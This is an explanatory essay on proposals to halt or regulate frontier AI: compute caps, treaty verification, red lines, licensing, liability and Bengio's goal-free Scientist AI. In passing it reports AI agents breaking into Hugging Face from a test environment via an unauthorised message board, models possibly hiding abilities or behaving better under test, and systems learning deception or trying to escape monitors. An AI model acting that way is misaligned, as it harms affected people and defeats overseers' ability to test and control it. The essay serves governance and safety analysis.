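The researchers admit that governments lack the will to sign this today, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding the rest in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar sequence in which countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, then decide whether to use it for a halt. A government that doubts the need for a halt could still agree to the first step.

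### Other compute caps

In 2023, before this treaty, Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which GPT-4 had probably already exceeded. The same cap would allow much more capable models today. The treaty's researchers use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would match one trained with about 27 times as much in late 2023, which is roughly the compute that outside estimates give for GPT-4.

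Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's maximum. It would also cap the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips at full capacity. A training run at that speed would reach the training cap in just under four months.

The speed cap applies to running finished models, which the treaty mostly leaves alone. A developer can get better answers from a finished model, without more training, by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. The treaty's researchers concede that the trend towards these methods could weaken their plan, which concentrates on training. But Aguirre's training cap is close to what the largest companies already use, so it would block further increases without reversing recent ones, whereas the treaty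 would make it illegal to train today's leading models again.

### How a ban would end

The treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests that the parties might lift it once alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has had years of success and experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence. The other suggested conditions are strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

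In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studied the exit terms of earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, germ warfare and the environment. None defined success and provided for the treaty to end when the parties achieved it. The terms mostly covered how long a treaty would run and how a dissatisfied country could leave.

Finke then rated seven ways of deciding when to relax a cap on training compute.

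| When the cap would rise | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless all parties consent | medium | high | low |
| After a fixed time | low | high | medium |
| When a country withdraws over extraordinary events | low | low | high |
| When AI has stopped causing incidents | medium | high | medium |
| When a global AI project exists | medium | high | low |
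| When safety research and society are ready | high | medium | medium |
| When a new body has written the conditions | not rated | not rated | high |

Readiness tracks the danger most closely, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, but governments might disagree with the council about how much unemployment matters compared with rogue AI, and reject its conclusion.

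A practical test might be easier to agree on, though it can give false comfort. Finke describes a company that paid people to try to make its model produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. The company then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends that the cap take effect at once and last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. If countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took that long, and he doesn't want members to lose their lead while they wait to leave.

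Finke's plan would let a country leave the cap after five years by refusing to extend it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want the cap to stay until all the important parties agree to lift it, which they expect to take decades. Finke's plan would be easier to sign, but it would also give companies a date to prepare for. Finke himself objects to fixed time limits because developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the wait getting ready to race.

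Neither plan includes the second condition in the superintelligence statement, strong public buy-in. Finke does not list it among his seven ways, and the treaty proposal does not include it among its conditions. People who signed the statement because they want a say in whether superintelligence should exist would not get one from either plan.

### Could anyone verify it?

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, has conceded that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous AI work, according to the summary of his talk *What Would It Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Finding the chips is easier. Scher and his co-authors think intelligence agencies can locate data centres with 100,000 chips without much trouble, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

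Burying a data centre would do little to hide it, because it would still need power. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a secret site with 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and one with 200,000 chips would need twenty.

Finding out what a known chip is doing is harder. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between chips, which would let a data centre run models for customers but not train large ones. Chips that report reliably on their own use would be less intrusive, but the treaty's drafters think these are two to five years away.

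Both methods are meant to detect training and reveal little about what a finished model is doing. The authors warned in 2025 that this gap would become serious once AI systems could do much of the research that produces better AI, though they saw no clear sign of such systems at the time. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies said they might be close to automating that research. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control how people use existing models, and the authors admit that such controls would be more invasive.

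That strengthens the complaint that a ban would need intolerable surveillance. On the panel where Hendrycks called for a pause, Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak said that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reported. Henri Mattila, in his interview with Krueger, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, worries that such controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business.

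Krueger replied that removing the chips is the way to avoid mass surveillance. If governments let dangerous AI spread until it runs on ordinary computers, he argued, they will be tempted to monitor what everyone does on them. They only have to watch a few giant data centres if they act while AI still depends on those, though he accepts that they might also need to monitor people who used to work in the chip industry.

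This works well for hardware but less well for research. The treaty proposal acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI, and that intelligence agencies might not notice. To find them, governments would have to watch people as well as buildings.

### Falling compute needs

A cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. An unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP could then achieve what takes 10^24 today. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven.

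The treaty proposal uses these figures to justify the research ban, and it would let the technical body lower the limits quickly if progress continued anyway. An emergency change would last 30 days unless the executive council confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people would break a research ban, but they expect most scientists to obey the law and the rest to have to work without money or colleagues.

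Some AI progress would probably continue despite the treaty. Its drafters say that world leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The treaty would therefore delay superintelligence, but nobody knows for how long.

### Would countries cheat?

Many critics accept that a worldwide halt would be good but expect each country to gain by breaking it. After the superintelligence statement appeared, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage.

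Nobody in this part of the debate is asking the United States to stop alone. The treaty proposal estimates that doing so would gain the world about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is false to say China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, because the chips come from so few factories that governments could stop everyone. His argument is strongest for the next few years, because China has its own chip industry, which is behind but would have a strong incentive to catch up.

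Aguirre and six co-authors use game theory to reply to the critics in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). They imagine two countries that can each race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both equally.

In a simplified version of the argument, two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races always beats one that pauses. Suppose a catastrophe is C times as bad as winning is good. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing country has an 85% chance of the prize and a 15% chance of catastrophe, worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A country whose rival pauses therefore does better by pausing too if it thinks C is more than about 2.3.

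But if my rival races, I should race too, because the danger exists whatever I do and racing at least gives me a chance of winning. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both countries pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on whether each country trusts the other to pause. If C is below 2.3, both will race even if each promises not to.

Roussel and colleagues find two more possibilities in their full model, which allows for uncertainty and for one country being ahead. If both countries fear the catastrophe enough, each will pause without needing to trust the other. If only the leader is afraid enough, it will pause while the country behind races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning and more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible both make a joint pause easier to sustain.

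The model is a reply to the claim that cheating is always the better choice, but it doesn't establish that a moratorium would hold. Much depends on how high governments think the risk is. At a risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, C has to exceed 9 in my simplified version before pausing is better. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but argue that fear of losing control is growing. Some of their evidence is letters and polls from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped found.

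Companies have shown some signs of being willing to pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. This fits the situation in the model where everyone is ready to stop once someone else does, so a pause depends on trust. But one expert thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

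### What people would give up

Supporters of a halt acknowledge that it would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The paper that sets out the draft treaty lists useful abilities that nobody would develop, losses for industry and investors, and the end of America's technological lead. The treaty is meant to limit these losses by letting people go on using existing models and by exempting specialised systems for work such as diagnosing disease and discovering drugs. Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to their models, and wants them to spend the pause making those models more reliable and secure. People would lose much more under Krueger's plan, because most of today's AI would disappear along with the chips.

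The treaty proposal argues that its burdens are justified because a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far beyond the risks society accepts elsewhere. It compares this with nuclear regulation, which imposes strict rules against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Mattila agrees that strict controls on nuclear weapons are a good idea but won't extend the comparison to software. In his introduction to the interview, he writes that those who want to restrict basic freedoms must make a reasoned case, and that nobody has yet shown him how the catastrophe would happen. Krueger had told him that nobody knows exactly how, and that it is reckless to gamble with the future.

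## Who would let development continue under red lines, licences and liability?

Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop frontier development because nobody can tell in advance which system will be fatal. Bengio, Hinton and Russell share that worry, but many of the rules they propose to governments would let companies continue under conditions. The law would ban a short list of behaviours and uses outright. Developers would have to show that a powerful system was safe before training or releasing it, and pay for any harm it caused.

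### The lines Chinese and Western scientists agreed on

A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that nobody may allow, whatever the benefits. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang started near Oxford in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they and Hinton signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its five lines would rule out any AI system that:

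- can copy or improve itself unless people have expressly agreed and are helping
- takes actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

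The other red lines depend on the one against deception, because a regulator can't enforce a ban on self-copying if a system can hide its ability to copy itself. The signers included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, so the list had some support inside companies that would have to obey it.

The red line on self-improvement has a large gap. It guards against an AI that improves itself in secret, but a company could still tell its AI agents to design their successor, with a manager approving the plan and engineers helping. *Pacing the Frontier*, from company scientists, warns of this development, and Bengio begs companies not to attempt it with untrusted AI.

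OpenAI's agents may already have crossed the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that they coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Whether they crossed the line depends on how much damage they did, and the statement sets no figure. Its signers had wanted reliable ways to measure such things before there was any serious risk of crossing a red line.

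The scientists have met three more times, and their requests have changed. This summary uses the statements and IDAIS's own account of its meetings.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | coordinated research and policy against unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | five red lines, and registration of the largest models and training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | proof to national authorities that a system will not cross the lines; agreements for emergencies |
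| Shanghai, July 2025 | safety checks before and after release; red lines that outsiders can verify; research on designs that are safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | testing and delayed release for models with dangerous hacking abilities; better defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks |

In Shanghai the scientists added the word "verifiable" because they believed some systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control. Their London statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report from the institute Zhang founded. The signers warn that criminals and terrorists with few resources will, within a year, gain some of the hacking abilities of states. They now want governments and developers to agree on levels of AI ability that trigger testing and a delay before release, and to write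 those levels into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises.

A threshold suits hacking better than a flat ban, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can also help the hospital find and fix its security flaws. The signers would let trusted defenders use a new model before everyone else. They worry most about freely downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

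### The Global Call and its deadline

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, took the idea of red lines to the United Nations. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced their campaign on 22 September, during the General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Tegmark, Hendrycks and OpenAI's Pachocki.

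The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It doesn't specify what the lines should be. The organisers give examples in a Q&A but say the campaign endorses none in particular.

Some proposed red lines concern how people use AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, kill without meaningful human control or run mass surveillance. Others concern what the AI does, such as replicating itself without permission or continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut it down. A government can obey a ban on AI nuclear launches by keeping officers in charge, but to obey a ban on self-replication, a developer has to know how its system will behave, which is much harder.

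The organisers report that the same six dangers came up in each of six workshops they held in five countries:

- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers nearly the same topics and adds AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights. This overlap is modest evidence of agreement, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and it is easier to agree on headings than on limits. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, thinks scientists can work out what to test and what evidence to demand, but warns that deciding where to put the lines would still be political even with good verification.

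With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no such agreement. On 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wants a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be late 2027.

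The closest thing to a new red line is Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's agreement in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. In September, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

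The campaign's deadline was never very realistic, and its organisers seem to have known this, since their own timetable had governments only starting negotiations by the end of 2026, through a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. They also hoped that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define the red lines. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group in consultations before that meeting to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop their own skills and equipment) first, while most other groups chose safety.

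Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*).

### Testing for something that has not happened

To enforce a red line before anyone gets hurt, a regulator has to test for behaviour that has not yet occurred. The easier part is testing what a model is able to do. Testers can put it in a sandbox, ask it to copy itself to another machine and see whether it succeeds. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers asked badly or gave it poor tools or too little time. In Finke's example, the public soon broke safeguards that had held up against paid testers.

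Tendencies are harder to test. Testers can't give a model control of a real power grid to see whether it would seize it, so they have to simulate one, and a capable model may notice the simulation. Hinton raised this problem on 6 October 2026 in an interview with the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), he warned that a model might conceal what it can do, or behave more safely under test than in use.

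Testing a model can also cause an accident. Hinton pointed out that a stored model does nothing by itself, and that the danger starts when a company runs it to find out how dangerous it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test environment.

Red lines can still do some good without a reliable test. If a system copies itself onto outside computers, investigators can establish that it did, and a law that forces the owner to withdraw it would give every developer a strong reason to learn how to prevent such copying. But this only works for visible acts, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a system had increased its power "unduly". A penalty would also come too late if the first breach caused a catastrophe.

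### Permission before training

Licensing instead requires the developer to show that a model is safe before proceeding, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

Bengio asked for red lines, licences and liability on 23 September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called on countries to agree that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to convince independent experts that each system was "safe to train" and, later, safe to release. They would need licences, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and liability insurance. They would also have to report every security incident, using a definition shared by all countries.

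The most demanding part of Bengio's proposal is that experts must judge a model "safe to train". Many proposals for testing concentrate on the moment before release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. By then thieves could have stolen it, or it could have escaped during testing. Bengio would have the experts decide before either can happen, so they would have to judge a system that nobody has built yet. They could look at the training plan, the company's security and the behaviour of smaller models, but would have to guess at the rest.

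Hinton's version is milder. In the October interview, he said he liked an idea he had heard at a closed briefing for American senators, that AI companies should have to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug companies do. At present, companies release a model and wait to see what goes wrong, which Huxiu says leaves them judging their own products.

He also said he did not want AI to stop. He said its uses in science, medicine and education are too valuable, and too much money depends on it. He thinks there may be only one or two years left to get regulation and safety testing ready.

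American drug law is stricter than Hinton's comparison suggests. A company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a trial is safe enough before it tries a drug on people. If running a powerful model can endanger the public, as in July, then training and testing it are more like a trial on people than work in a closed laboratory. The comparison with drugs would then support Bengio's two-stage licence as well as Hinton's single approval.

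Supporters of licensing can answer the obvious complaint, that the tests are too weak to justify a licence, by pointing to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Its American distributor applied to the FDA in 1960, and the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing because the company's evidence was poor. She did not know about the birth defects, and nobody had a good test for them. The rule protected Americans because the company had to show that the drug was safe and Kelsey was willing to refuse. But she was blocking a single company's sedative, while a regulator who held back a frontier model would face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world and pressure from a government worried about China.

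### Putting a number on the risk

Russell wants to give the regulator a firmer basis for saying no. In 2024 he, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others proposed in *Science* that frontier AI should have safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Russell also wants AI developers to calculate the chance of losing control and show that it is below a limit, much as a nuclear operator has to calculate the chance of a meltdown.

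An AI regulator would set a limit on how much risk a system may pose. American nuclear regulators, for example, want a reactor's core to suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The developer would submit a calculation of its system's risk, independent experts would check it, and the company could go ahead only if the result was below the limit. One advantage is that this would separate the public debate about how much risk to accept from the engineers' debate about whether a given system meets the limit.

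A developer could try to show by testing that a system meets the ceiling. If the system goes badly wrong in a fraction p of its tasks, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below the ceiling, the developer needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5 percent when p equals the ceiling, which takes roughly 3/p tests. For a ceiling of one in a million, that is about three million tests without a failure.

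Developers can automate tests, so running three million may be feasible. But the formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. If a model can recognise tests, it could pass all three million and the regulator would learn nothing about how it behaves in real use. The ceiling also applies per task, so if a popular model handled a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day.

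Nuclear engineers cannot wait for thousands of meltdowns to measure the risk either, so they estimate it from the known failure rates of a plant's parts. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not independent, because one tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators.

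An AI developer can't yet do even this much. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can give them failure rates as engineers can for pumps. The developer could instead try to estimate failure rates for the safeguards around the model, such as the sandbox, the monitoring software and the staff who can switch it off. But a capable system trying to escape will look for a way past all of them together. Their failures would therefore not be independent, and multiplying the rates would give a reassuring figure with little meaning.

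For now, scientists can only offer opinions about the risk. Hinton said in September 2026 that estimates rest on instinct, and that the honest range for the chance of losing control is well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). He was talking about systems more intelligent than people. Today's models may well be much safer, but nobody has a method that would show it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing the risk of losing control among the problems researchers still need to work on.

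The strictness of a licence depends almost entirely on the evidence the regulator accepts. If the regulator required proof that the risk was at most one in a million, no company could get a licence for superintelligence, which would amount to the prohibition that Bengio, Hinton and Russell have endorsed. If the regulator accepted today's tests, companies would probably keep going at nearly their present speed. Russell seems content with the strict version, since he has described that prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures. Hinton says AI development can't stop, so he presumably has in mind an approval that companies can get. Bengio did not tell the Security Council how much proof would be enough.

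### Making developers pay

Under liability law, a company knows it will have to pay for the harm its system causes, and it decides for itself how careful to be. It does not have to prove beforehand that the system is safe.

Under fault-based liability, also called negligence, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as an inequality, in which a company is at fault for omitting a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the loss it would have prevented (P) times the size of that loss (L). A court can apply this to a missing guard rail, but with frontier AI, P may be unknown to both the victims and the company, and nobody has settled what a reasonable developer does.

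Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to activities that remain dangerous even when done well, such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that the rule should also cover training and releasing advanced AI. A strictly liable company has to consider whether to release a model at all, as well as how to release it carefully. The 2024 article in *Science* stayed closer to the fault-based rule, proposing that developers be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have let the state sue developers who neglected precautions.

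The table shows how much weight a company that cares only about money should give to a 1 percent chance that its new model will cause $500 billion of damage to other people.

| Situation | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Fault-based liability, and the company took reasonable care | nothing |
| Strict liability, and the company can pay in full | $5 billion |
| Strict liability, but the company owns only $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
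| The same company, with compulsory insurance for another $200 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| The damage includes human extinction | nothing |

A company can't lose more than it has, so causing damage worth ten times its assets costs it no more than causing just enough to bankrupt it. Extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives executives no reason to avoid extinction beyond those they already have for wanting to stay alive.

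Compulsory insurance helps when a company would go bankrupt before it could pay for the harm it caused. The company pays a premium before anything goes wrong, and a more dangerous model costs more to insure. An insurer with $200 billion at stake would also want to inspect the company's security, and could refuse cover. This gives the regulator a second set of inspectors, who lose money if they are too lenient.

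But an insurer would not survive extinction either, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. It may also refuse to cover very large disasters that people survive. Nuclear power, one of Bengio's examples, had this problem from the start. American operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident up to roughly $16 billion, where the law caps their liability. Governments might have to accept a similar cap for AI companies, which would shield them from the largest claims.

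Weil would deal with the uninsurable risk by making companies pay for near misses. If a system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that a court values at $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. To charge the company that amount on average, before any catastrophe happens, the court would have to set damages for a near miss at $100 billion.

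This proposal is clever but has weaknesses. The court would need the same probabilities that developers cannot provide in a safety case. American courts usually keep punitive damages below ten times the victim's actual loss, so legislators would have to change the law. A catastrophe without earlier near misses would never lead to a payment.

Near-miss damages could also undermine Bengio's request that companies report all security incidents, because a company that might owe $100 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. Since the 1970s, by contrast, American pilots who report their own unintended mistakes to a programme run by NASA have generally escaped penalties for them. A government could both require reports and punish near misses, but it would need inspectors to find the incidents that companies left out.

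### Who would gain, and who would stay outside

Some critics worry more about rules that favour the largest companies than about weak rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and LeCun later accused the heads of the leading AI companies of trying to capture their regulators. Large firms can afford safety cases and insurance premiums that would put a small rival out of business. Drug regulation gives some support to this worry, since the FDA gets nearly half its budget from industry fees. Under the London statement, developers would even set the thresholds jointly with governments.

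A regulator can spare small firms by licensing only the most capable systems, which small firms don't build because training them costs too much. Hinton observed in his October interview that big AI companies say they support sensible regulation but tend to dislike it once it becomes specific. That would be odd if they expected those rules to protect them, though they may just want to design the rules themselves.

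Finding the independent experts is the harder problem. Many of the people who best understand frontier systems work for the companies or hope to, and outsiders usually see only what a company shows them. Bengio told the Security Council that science needs "true scientific independence from the companies", but he did not say who would pay for it.

Licensing could also increase the danger Bengio fears, that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else. If only three or four companies could get a licence, even fewer people would control the technology, and governments would decide who they were. In the speech he asked for a move from concentrated power to a global dialogue, which is more an aim than a safeguard. Licence conditions could limit who may use a system and for what, but he did not propose any.

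The other large objection is that a national licence applies only within one country. In Beijing, the IDAIS scientists proposed that countries open their markets only to AI from places whose rules met a global standard, with an international audit to check. A developer in a country with no rules would then lose most of its customers. The scientists returned to the idea in Venice, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

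National rules are also growing more alike without a treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds a shared instinct from Europe to the Gulf that someone should test models for the same four dangers before they go on sale. California, New York and China all require reports of serious incidents. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

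Controlling access to its market gives a government little power over a system that nobody sells. A company could keep its best model for internal use and have it design the next one, and an army could build its own. Bengio's requirement to prove that a system is safe to train would cover both cases, but only the government where the training happens can enforce it, which for most frontier systems means the United States or China.

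## Can safer AI designs take the place of restrictions?

The case for bans, licences and liability rests on the assumption that companies will keep trying to build dangerous kinds of AI. Bengio, Russell and Hinton have each also proposed a different kind of AI that would be safe by design. Bengio wants a system with no goals. Russell's system would try to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what they are, and Hinton's would care about people as a mother cares about her baby. If one of these designs worked as well as today's models, governments might need to forbid much less.

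### Intelligence without goals

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, is non-agentic, meaning it would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of affecting the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and let the system affect the world only by stating probabilities.

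They blame current training methods for giving AI unwanted goals. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing, and it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter or deceive.

Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model produces theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. The inference machine uses these theories to work out how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true.

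Suppose someone asks whether a factory's waste will poison a river. One theory, with a probability of 70 percent, gives a 1 percent chance of poisoning. A rival theory, with a probability of 30 percent, gives a 50 percent chance. The system would weight each estimate by its theory's probability and answer (0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 50%), or about 16 percent. If it had used only the more probable theory, it would have answered 1 percent.

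LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, could use mostly the same training text as the companies do, but label it differently. It would normally label a sentence from the internet as "someone wrote X", and the system would have to work out why they wrote it. If many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief, according to the summary of Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours. Only things like measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would count as facts.

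LawZero would also try to keep Scientist AI from developing goals. The system would remember nothing from one question to the next, which would make it hard to carry out a plan over time. It would learn from a fixed collection of data, and its trainers would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. It would therefore gain nothing by making its forecasts come true, unlike a forecaster who earns a bonus for being right.

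### Blocking an agent's actions

Bengio and his co-authors expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out.

Suppose a water company tells its agent never to endanger the public, and the agent proposes to switch off a pump for repairs. The guardrail would work like this:

1. It lists the plausible meanings of the rule. "Endanger" might cover only direct injury, or it might include leaving a hospital without water for an hour.
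2. It estimates the probability that switching off the pump would break the rule under at least one of those meanings.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, it blocks the action. The company can then ask a person to decide or use a simpler AI.

A vague rule would make the guardrail more cautious, but an agent trying to finish a job might pick whichever meaning of the rule lets it continue.

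The same check can apply to Scientist AI's own answers, since a truthful answer can be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it, the answer raises the odds about tenfold. A guardrail that allowed only a fivefold increase would withhold it.

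Choosing the threshold is partly a political decision. Suppose the guardrail's estimates are accurate and it blocks anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Actions just above that line would be harmless about 999 times out of 1,000, so customers would complain about pointless refusals. But if agents took a million actions a day that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm, the guardrail would allow them all and about 500 would do harm. That might be acceptable for lost files but not for power cuts. Companies competing for customers would want a loose threshold, so a government that wanted a strict one would probably have to impose it.

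Bengio and colleagues write that the guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies even if it never sold an agent.

### Bengio's change of outlook

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He said he had felt desperate three years earlier because he had no idea how to solve the problem. There had been no single breakthrough, but his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He thought this would take "a reasonable number of years".

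In April he gave 80,000 Hours a more specific reason. He had spent about eight months on the mathematics, turning an intuition he had held for almost two years into precise conditions under which the system would be safe.

In this work, published in July, he and his colleagues argue that a predictor with a hidden goal could cause a great disaster only by making many wrong predictions that fit together, such as underestimating the danger of every step in a long plan. Very few of the predictors that training could produce would make exactly those mistakes, and training would not reward them for it.

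Before training, developers set a neural network's numbers at random, and each setting gives a different predictor. Suppose these predictors are sorted into groups by how closely they match the ideal answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, times the most that training could multiply that share. If no group has more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

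I chose those numbers for illustration, because nobody has measured R or C. The team argues that both should be small, but training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, and the proof depends on this effect being small. They also describe what properly labelled data would look like, but don't provide a finished method for labelling it. They have shown that a system meeting certain conditions would be safe, but they still have to build one and check that it meets them.

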